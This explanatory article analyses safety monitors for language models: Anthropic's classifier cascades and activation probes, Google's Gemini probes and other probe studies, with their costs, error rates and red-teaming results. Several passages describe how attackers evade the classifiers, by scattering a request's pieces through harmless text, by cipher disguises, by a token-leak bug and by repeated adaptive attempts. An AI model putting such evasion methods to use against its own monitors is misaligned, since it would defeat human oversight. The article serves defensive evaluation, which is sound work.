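The input classifier was supposed to prevent this, and its training data included prompts that set up such codes. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it by breaking a request into pieces and scattering them through harmless material. Neither classifier then had enough information, because the prompt looked harmless until the model put the pieces together, and the response looked harmless without the prompt.

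These disguises also make the deployed model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. An attacker would therefore get worse instructions, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

An exchange classifier removes the split by judging the prompt first, then repeatedly judging the prompt and the unfinished response together as new tokens arrive in batches. It stores its computations for the earlier text so it doesn't have to start over with each batch. Cunningham and colleagues ran an input classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 on the whole exchange, without training a new model. This probably worked because an input classifier already learns to detect ciphers, and a scattered request often looks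 like a cipher once the model reassembles it.

The drawback was that the classifiers now needed 50% more compute. The original pair had used a smaller model for responses, but now every token of every response had to go through Haiku.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

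c = c₁ + f·c₂.

The larger classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one was an internal Anthropic model that used about a third as much compute. The smaller one escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on one exchange takes one unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average.

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, so a cascade that escalated nothing would still use 0.33 units. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used far less compute.

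An activation probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the deployed model has already computed. Using Google's openly available Gemma models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier.

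| Arrangement | First stage | Second stage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on all traffic | none | 1 | 1 |
| Small classifier, 10% escalated | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe, 5.5% escalated | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Replacing the small classifier with the probe cuts the cascade's compute by a factor of about eight. In the published figures, which set the original pair of classifiers at 100, the exchange classifier uses 150, the cascade of two classifiers 27.8, and the probe cascade 3.5. Some of the drop from 150 to 27.8 came from newer models and more efficient software, and the rest came from the cascade. Anthropic estimates that the probe system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

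### How large a classifier a probe can match

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. All the networks came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest stood in for the deployed model, and the separate classifiers cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run. The team trained the probes and classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which requested information about biological weapons.

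The best probes performed about as well as the 2% classifier, or slightly better. Performance depended heavily on how a probe combined its token scores. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the 0.6% classifier. In a long prompt, a few dangerous sentences hardly change the average. If 40 tokens out of 2,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.067, barely above what a harmless prompt would get. A better probe kept a running average that gave recent tokens more weight, and used its highest value as the score for the prompt. In this example, that value would be close to 0.9.

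The team also tried a method halfway between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained a copy of the deployed model's last layer to detect harmful prompts, and used the deployed model's own computations for all earlier layers. This matched the 25% classifier while running only one extra layer. Retraining more layers, up to half of the network, brought no clear improvement, apparently because the early layers of a large model already compute most of what a classifier needs.

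The study covered only prompts, and nobody had attacked the probes directly. Its human-written attacks came from red-teamers who were trying to break other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is already manipulating. A cascade might add another weakness, since an attack that fools the probe never reaches the stronger classifier.

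### Training a probe to score unfinished responses

For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe to judge responses as well as prompts, with a new score after every token. They joined the activations of all the model's layers at token t into one long vector x_t. The probe turns this vector into a weighted sum, called a logit, which goes into the sigmoid function:

z_t = w·x_t + b

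Single tokens sometimes produce a high logit for no good reason, and one such spike would be enough to stop a harmless response. During training, the probe therefore averages the latest 16 logits:

m_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token in a 16-token window has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have logits of −2, the average is about −1.4 and the score is 0.20. Without averaging, the score at that token would be above 0.99. A window of 16 tokens worked best in the team's tests. Shorter windows let more spikes through, and much longer ones also did worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages.

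In deployment, the probe uses a running average instead:

a_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·a_{t−1}

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average forgets older tokens. The system stores only the previous value of a for each conversation, whereas a 16-token window would require the last 16 logits. After the switch, the probe runs with slightly different smoothing than it was trained with. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the running average, because the window already worked well.

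The labels are the harder problem, because they apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to score every token. Suppose responses A and B answer the same prompt and open with the same harmless paragraph about the history of chemistry. A, labeled "harmful", goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent, and B, labeled "harmless", goes on to describe the treaty that bans nerve agents. The deployed model works from left to right, so its activations during the shared paragraph are identical in both cases, and the probe has to give the paragraph the same score in each.

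An ordinary loss trains the probe to score every token in A close to 1 and every token in B close to 0. A score of p in the shared paragraph adds −log(p) to the loss for A and −log(1 − p) for B. At p = 0.05, the right score for a harmless paragraph, the two add up to 3.05. At p = 0.5, they add up to only 1.39, the lowest possible total. Training therefore pushes the probe to score the paragraph at 0.5. That score matches the chance that the response will end badly, since one of the two does, but it is too high for the harmless text so far. To avoid stopping responses like B halfway through their first paragraph, a company would have to raise its threshold, and the probe would then miss more harmful text.

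The remedy is to give the tokens different weights in the loss:

L = Σ v_t · ℓ(y, σ(m_t)), with v_t = exp(m_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(m_s/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange and ℓ is the ordinary loss for one score. The weights v_t sum to 1 and are largest where the averaged logit is highest. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest logits. The sums start at the sixteenth token, when the window is full.

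Suppose A has 50 positions in its opening with an averaged logit of −3, and 50 harmful positions with an averaged logit of 3. The opening gets about 0.25% of the total weight, so the probe can give it a low score with almost no penalty if it gives the harmful part a high one. Suppose B has 99 positions at −3 and a single false peak at 3. That one position gets about 80% of the weight, so the penalty is severe. This matches how the system is used, where one high score is enough to stop a response.

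The original output classifier used a related approach, in which training gradually shifted from scoring every position separately to using the highest score so far. When only the highest score counts, each training step uses just one position per response, which can make training unstable. The weighted loss still gives the other positions a little weight. In the team's comparison, training with the weighted loss produced a classifier that stopped more jailbreaks than either the highest-score method or the gradual shift. The averaging and the weighting each helped separately, and using both worked best.

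Cunningham and colleagues tested this probe on about 7,000 red-team exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. They set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

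This seems a large advance on the 2025 study, where a probe matched a classifier about 2% of the deployed model's size. Haiku models are much larger than that, judging by the roughly 25% that Claude 3.5 Haiku added to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the two studies used different models and tests, so part of the difference may not be due to the probe's design.

### Combining the probe with a Claude classifier

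In the production system, the second stage does not simply overrule the probe. For escalated exchanges, the final logit combines both:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

On the red-team exchanges, the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They also did better than the Haiku classifier paired with the smaller separate classifier, a pairing that takes more compute to run.

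The likely reason is that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. If two classifiers' random errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging their logits multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. This removes 5% of the variance when ρ is 0.9 and 25% when ρ is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of classifiers ranked the attacks, and found that the probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than the two separate classifiers agreed with each other. All of them had learned from the same kind of data.

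The combination stopped more attacks, which is better evidence that a classifier contributes something useful than disagreement alone, since random scores would also disagree with any classifier's scores. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used for the test, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

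The probe and the separate classifier probably make different mistakes because they take different inputs. The deployed model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, so some of the request's meaning should be present in the activations the probe reads. A separate classifier has to decode the disguise itself, often with a smaller network. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The 2025 study's claim on this point was more cautious, and the later red-teaming tested it only partially, because attacks had to get past the whole system, not just the probe.

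For a similar reason, a first stage that uses little compute can sometimes make a system more accurate as well as more efficient. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades slightly outperformed their strongest classifier alone. With a low enough threshold, the first stage cleared many harmless prompts that the strongest classifier would have flagged by mistake, while clearing few harmful ones. They also suggested having the first stage sort prompts into harmless, harmful and unsure, the two-threshold arrangement that Google later tested with Gemini.

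The second stage is a Claude model fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one Claude model is still judging another. Constitutional Classifiers therefore show that a company can limit self-monitoring to about one exchange in eighteen, but not that a company can do without it. Any blind spot the two models share would remain, except where the probe's score is high enough to compensate.

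### What the red-teaming can establish

Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the table, which are not from their paper, show the true rates reasonably compatible with each count, assuming successful attacks occur independently.

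| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

A true rate of 15 vulnerabilities per million queries would fit all four counts, even though the measured rates fall from top to bottom. If the probe system were as easy to break as the original pair, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. One more vulnerability would have doubled the probe system's rate, making it higher than the rates of the two versions before it.

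The evidence for judging prompts and responses together is somewhat stronger. All three newer systems do this, and they had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If they were no better than the original pair, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear by chance about 4.5% of the time.

The campaigns also differed in ways that this calculation doesn't account for. The original pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the probe system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the payments and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier to find. The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort, because a skilled person may learn more from a hundred attempts than a beginner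 does from ten thousand.

The time that attacks took to develop doesn't settle the matter either. The one successful attack on the probe system took 30 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that every other system's first vulnerability was found sooner. But the fastest of 13 attacks will usually take less time than a single attack, even if the systems are equally strong. Attacks on the cascade of two classifiers took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one on the probe system.

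The results for universal jailbreaks are similar. Four attacks on the original pair got all eight questions answered with at least half the usual detail, and one attack on the exchange classifier did so after 100 hours of work. No attack in the programme did so against the probe system. Against the cascade of two classifiers, no attack in the programme got all the answers in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme therefore doesn't measure what the most capable attackers can do.

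Automated attacks may now provide a harder test of the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Finding more jailbreaks would also make it easier to detect differences between two versions of a classifier.

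Some failures have nothing to do with the classifier's accuracy. In the 2025 red-teaming, one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. A classifier also can't detect anything in traffic it doesn't run on, such as the contractor exchanges described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

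### Refusals, and who receives them

On production traffic, the original pair refused 0.073% of queries, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the cascade of two classifiers 0.036%, and the probe system 0.050%. The probe system's figure comes from a month in which it scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. Out of a million queries, the probe would send 55,000 to the Haiku classifier, which would refuse 500 and clear the other 99% or so.

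Anthropic describes the probe system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which measured an earlier set of classifiers. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the original pair. The probe system refuses about 40% more queries than the cascade it replaced, and its main advantage over that cascade is that it uses an eighth of the compute.

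The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues give no figure. All the classifiers flagged WildChat conversations at the same rate, but few of those conversations are about laboratory work.

The second stage should correct many of these false flags, but probably not all. Because the probe has a 55% weight in the combined logit, a benign question that gets a very high probe score can still be refused even if the Haiku classifier scores it as harmless. If the probe's logit is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the combined logit is 1.3, or a score of 0.79. Whether that leads to a refusal depends on the threshold, which Anthropic has not published.

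False flags in science remained a problem for Anthropic's later models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. When they flagged a biology question, a less capable model answered it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests, with the largest benefits for everyday health questions and for education. The size of the reduction suggests that most of the earlier flags were mistakes. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work while it tries to improve them.

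## Google's activation probes tested against prompted Gemini models

Google DeepMind compared its probes with language models that it had only prompted, including the monitored model itself, whereas Anthropic mostly used classifiers it had trained for the same task. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro to judge the same requests. On a weighted measure of error, the probe they selected did better than Flash Lite and somewhat worse than Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

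These probes classify prompts, including the earlier turns of a conversation, but not responses, so the results don't show whether a probe can tell a harmful answer from a refusal or stop an answer partway through. The test also doesn't cover innocent-looking prompts that lead the model to write something harmful. The error rates may not apply to responses. GLiNER Guard, for example, classified responses less accurately than prompts.

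Cyberattacks are a hard subject for any monitor because security professionals have good reasons to ask questions similar to those attackers ask. The test included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

### Finding one request in a million tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several codebases, and a harmful request might take up only fifty of them. To test this case, Kramár and colleagues added code to short harmful requests, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They built harmless long prompts the same way from ordinary coding questions, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

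The team trained the selected probe without long prompts because their activations don't fit in the memory of the training hardware. The paper's appendix lists 3,175 training examples, of which only 41 are multi-turn conversations and the rest are short prompts. A probe's performance on long prompts therefore depended on how it combined its token scores.

A mean linear probe gives every token the same weight, so the dilution Anthropic found in its 2025 study becomes extreme in a 900,000-token prompt. If 50 harmful tokens each score 13 higher than ordinary text, they raise the prompt's average by only about 0.0007.

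An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector y_j. It then computes

s = Σ a_j · (v·y_j), with a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_i exp(q·y_i)

The learned vector v determines how harmful a token looks, and q determines the token's weight a_j. The weights add up to 1. The probes have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and combine their results.

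This works well on short prompts but still dilutes a harmful passage in a very long one. Suppose the 50 harmful tokens each have a value of 5 and all others have a value of −3, and that each harmful token gets about 3,000 (e⁸) times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 5,000-token prompt, the harmful tokens hold 97% of the total weight and the final score is 0.99. In a 900,000-token prompt, they hold only 14% because there are so many ordinary tokens, and the score drops to 0.13.

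Taking the maximum, s = max_j (v·y_j), prevents the other tokens in a long prompt from diluting a harmful token's score. Kramár and colleagues call probes of this kind MultiMax. However, every extra token is another chance for a false flag. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, and such errors are independent, a 1,000-token prompt is falsely flagged 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6% of the time.

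The selected probe takes the maximum of rolling means. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one:

s = max_t ( Σ a_j · (v·y_j) / Σ a_j ), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

The average covers only the text inside the window, so the surrounding code can't dilute a harmful sentence. A single stray token is usually averaged with nine others, which limits its effect. Anthropic's streaming probe averages 16 tokens for a similar reason.

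The results on long prompts were as follows.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Weighted mean over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear | Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe | Maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |
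| Attention, trained on long prompts too | Weighted mean over the whole prompt | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The published percentages imply that the mean linear probe caught two of 231 long attacks, while the selected probe missed seven. The running average comes from Anthropic's 2025 study, where it worked well, but in Google's tests it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training may be part of the problem. In a separate test on public datasets, the team's linear probes did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, which the researchers attribute to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

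The last row shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it has seen some in training, but this training took 22 times as much compute. The better aggregation gets most of the benefit without the extra compute. But it has no general advantage, since the plain attention probe did as well as any other on twelve public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at using the maximum on its own. Its best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Overall, that design's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

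The test favours monitors that detect short harmful passages, because its long attacks were short requests surrounded by code. A long prompt could instead spread its harmful purpose across many files, so that no ten-token passage looks harmful on its own. The test doesn't include such prompts, though a probe might still detect them because each token's activations reflect the text before it.

### What the weighted error counts

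To rank monitors on a single scale, Kramár and colleagues combined nine error rates. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on near-misses a weight of 2. The published totals match the following formula to within rounding:

E = (50·a + 5·m + 2·h) / 57

Here a is the average false positive rate on short and long ordinary prompts, m is the average miss rate on five kinds of attack, and h is the average false positive rate on the two sets of near-misses. For Flash, a is 0.5%, m is 11.5% and h is 16.9%, so E is (25 + 57.5 + 33.8) / 57, or 2.04%, even though Flash misses more than a tenth of attacks on average.

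The formula weights the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. This protects users from false alarms less than it may seem, because the weights apply to rates and harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 1,000 of 10 million prompts are harmful, lowering the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points avoids about 10,000 false flags, while lowering the miss rate by one percentage point catches 10 more attacks. Both changes improve the score equally, so at this base rate one caught attack counts as much as 1,000 avoided false flags.

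Kramár and colleagues had earlier tried a weight of 1 on misses instead of 5. The selected probe then had a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But at the stricter thresholds used with that weight, it missed 17% of short attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones. The team considered such miss rates too high and changed the weight. The earlier weight helped the probe because its threshold could be adjusted to match, while the prompted models gave only a verdict, so their error rates stayed the same.

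### The selected probe against three Gemini models

The main results use the final weights.

| | Selected probe | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, long | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Near-misses, short | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Near-misses, multi-turn | 11.5% | 14.8% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
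| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Multi-turn | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Automated red teaming | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.64%** | **3.71%** | **2.04%** | **2.21%** |

Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the probe, which takes a plain maximum at inference time, outperforms all the language models. But their table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, and among the language models only Flash Lite has a higher error.

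The probe most clearly outperformed Flash on known jailbreaks and on near-misses, where it raised about half as many false flags. Flash did much better on multi-turn attacks. The probe's training data included only 41 multi-turn conversations, which gave it little chance to learn how an attack develops over several messages, so this gap might shrink with more data.

Pro is larger than Flash, but its weighted error is slightly higher. It flagged fewer prompts than Flash in every harmless category and missed more in every category of attack. This suggests that Pro requires stronger evidence to call a prompt harmful, not that it understands prompts less well. A threshold would correct this, but the team used only the models' yes-or-no verdicts. The team also tried eight other instructions, and each one that reduced one kind of error increased the other, much as moving a threshold would.

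In the table, Flash does not appear unusually good or bad at judging its own traffic. But the judges read users' requests, not text that any Gemini model had written, so these results cannot show whether a model favours its own work.

The comparison is also uneven, because Kramár and colleagues trained the probe on labelled examples of cyberattacks but gave the Gemini models only an instruction. Fine-tuned classifiers like Anthropic's Haiku ones are a stronger baseline, and the Google study includes no fine-tuned Gemini model. The study does show that a probe can replace a small prompted model from the same family, since Flash Lite costs far more to run and missed more than half of the long attacks.

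Neither the probe nor Flash could block prompts on its own without many false refusals. If the probe flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts, it produces about 70,000 false flags in 10 million prompts. If those prompts include 1,000 attacks and the probe catches 91% of them, about 1% of its flags are attacks. For Flash, the figure would be about 3%. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false flags, because the short ordinary prompts in the test were all about coding, which is closer to the subject than most conversations are.

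The gap between the probe and Flash is small given the size of the test. The published rates imply 812 long ordinary prompts, of which the probe flagged ten and Flash six. Because of the weight of 50, those four extra prompts account for about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.6-point gap.

The paper's error bars are wide and measure different things for the two kinds of monitor. For each probe design, the team trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. The probe's error bar shows how much the result would vary if they repeated this procedure. Flash's error bar shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. The probe's result also depends on that test set, so its error bar understates the total uncertainty.

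### Sending only uncertain prompts to Gemini

In the two-threshold cascade, the language model decides only the prompts whose probe scores fall between the thresholds. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can't flag anything alone, and the final score for an escalated exchange still includes the probe's score.

Raising the lower threshold lets the probe clear more prompts by itself but risks more missed attacks. Lowering the upper threshold lets it flag more prompts by itself but risks more false alarms. To find good pairs of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then assign prompts to the probe, working inward from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they take prompts from whichever end adds less error per language model call avoided. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right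 where the language model is wrong.

The best combination sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. The team reports that it cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case. An appendix says about 3% of cases were sent to Flash, which fits that cost better. The low cost could also be explained by the prompts sent to Flash being short, since long prompts cost more to judge.

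The cascade outperforms both the probe and Flash alone because it sends Flash the prompts with middling scores, which the probe most often gets wrong, and leaves the probe those with extreme scores, where it can be more reliable than Flash. Sending a random 8% of cases to Flash would instead give an error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, barely better than the probe alone. Sending Flash more cases than the optimal share made the results worse.

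The size of the accuracy gain is unclear, and the gain is much less certain than the cost saving. Most of the error bars along the curve overlap, and the team appears to have picked the best point from the test results, which would slightly overstate the cascade's performance. The researchers also calculated the cascade's error bar by treating its error as a weighted average of the probe's and Flash's, which assumes that the deferred cases are typical.

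Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, even though the team didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning before it answered. Pro did worse because it missed more attacks, so an instruction to be more cautious might have changed this result.

### Miss rates under automated red teaming

The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks generated by an automated red-teaming system, while Flash Lite missed 41.8%, Pro 33.9% and Flash 20.7%. To exclude rewritten prompts that had lost their harmful purpose, the test counted an attack only if Gemini's response was at least as harmful as the one a version without safety training gave to the original request.

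Miss rates varied widely among the other probes. A twenty-head version of the selected probe missed 50.6%, and the variant that takes a plain maximum missed 23.0%, close to Flash's rate. An attention probe that switched to a maximum after training had the lowest miss rate, 3.9%, but it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, so it would be useless in practice.

An attacker can try again, so the miss rate for a single attempt understates the problem. If five attempts were independent, at least one would get past the selected probe 94% of the time and past Flash 69% of the time. The true figures are probably lower because attempts at the same request resemble one another, and a company can also suspend an account after repeated flags. Even so, Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Google has put probes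 based on this work into Gemini products, where they can still catch people who make less effort.

### Probes against language models from other companies

The Google study covers one company's models and mostly private data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the openly available Gemma 3 27B with language models from several companies. Every monitor judged the prompts in the test set of WildGuardMix, a public collection that includes many adversarial requests.

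| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | 0.885 |
| Linear probe | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.866 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 0.832 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.820 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.769 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.699 |

The linear probe has 5,377 parameters and matched GPT-4o-mini. The polynomial probe has about 1.4 million and adds terms to the linear formula that depend on combinations of activations:

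s = b + w·z + Σ_r λ_r·(u_r·z)² + Σ_r μ_r·(t_r·z)³ + …

Here z is the average of the prompt's activations, and the other symbols are learned. A squared term can capture, for example, that two features together suggest harm when neither does alone. The probe computes the terms in order, up to the fifth power, and stops as soon as the score is close enough to 0 or 1. This is two-threshold deferral within a single probe, where uncertain prompts go to higher-order terms instead of a language model. The linear part is enough for most prompts, so the average computation stays close to that of a linear probe.

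Oldfield and colleagues caution that they trained the probes on WildGuardMix's training data, while the language models had only an untuned, general instruction. The probes had thus learned this dataset's distinction between harmful and harmless, which helps on its test set but not elsewhere. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, precision was 44% for the polynomial probe and 33% for the linear probe, though both still caught around 80% of the toxic prompts. Many of the false flags were for requests that are acceptable under ToxicChat's labels, such as one for bikini wallpapers.

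The newest comparison uses long sessions in which an AI agent works on a computer. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe for Beam against prompted language models from other companies and against an attention probe similar in design to Google's. They labelled each passage of a session separately, so they could check whether a monitor flagged the harmful part or something else in the same session. The results below use thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught more of the harmful passages than the other two language models.

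| | Beam probe | Attention probe | Kimi K3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 88.4% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 6.3% | 2.9% |

The Beam probe's large lead on passages almost disappeared for whole sessions. A harmful session contained about nine harmful passages on average, and a monitor has to catch only one of them to flag the session. The gap widened again under a stricter threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless sessions, where the Beam probe caught 80% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 65%. The attention probe found harmful sessions almost as well as the Beam probe but was much worse at locating the harmful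 passages within them. Its attention average covers all the text so far and can stay high after a harmful passage has ended, which may explain why the probe flagged so many harmless passages.

On single requests, the language models did better than the probes when few false flags were acceptable. Kimi K3 also flagged only one of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.03%), while the Beam probe flagged 0.56% and the attention probe 1.62%. This comparison is biased towards Kimi K3, which judged most sessions once as a whole, while the probes scored every token and so had many more chances to raise a false flag. The passage results are biased towards the Beam probe, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same labelling procedure.

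A probe's success may not depend on information that only the activations contain. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of monitor on a different task, detecting when a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. One kind used the model's original activations, and the other was trained on its activations from rereading an altered transcript. When the altered transcript repeated the original text word for word, monitors with the original activations beat the strongest rereading monitor by at most 0.014 AUROC. The gap was wider when the transcript paraphrased the text, at about 0.1 for one of the models.

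## Monitors that score a response while it is being written

A monitor that runs while the model writes can stop a harmful response after a sentence or two. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested ResponseGuard, a safety classifier for text and images, by feeding it harmful answers one sentence at a time. The classifier interrupted 95.0% of them before the end and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer. However, ResponseGuard's developers had chosen the threshold to get early stops, not to keep false alarms rare.

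Such a monitor has to judge unfinished text. A response that opens with a list of household chemicals may go on to explain how to store them or how to make a poisonous gas. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the missing later tokens as a basic limit of this kind of monitoring.

### Many checks, many false alarms

If a monitor makes n independent checks on a harmless response, each with a false positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

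1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 independent checks per response and a 0.1% false positive rate per check, a monitor would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless responses (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). To keep the rate per response at 0.1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.001%.

Real checks are correlated, which usually lowers the share of harmless responses that are falsely flagged. The 51st check covers the same text as the 50th plus a few more tokens, so the two scores tend to be close. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without an assumption about correlation, this share can be anywhere from p to n·p, here from 0.1% to 10%. The more tightly the false flags cluster, the lower the share. On average, 100 checks at 0.1% produce 0.1 false flags per harmless response, however correlated they are. If each affected response gets 20 false flags, only 0.1 / 20, or 0.5%,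 of harmless responses are affected.

A false positive rate per token is therefore a poor measure of how many users a monitor will interrupt. The company has to measure the rate on whole responses, counting a response as flagged if any check flags it.

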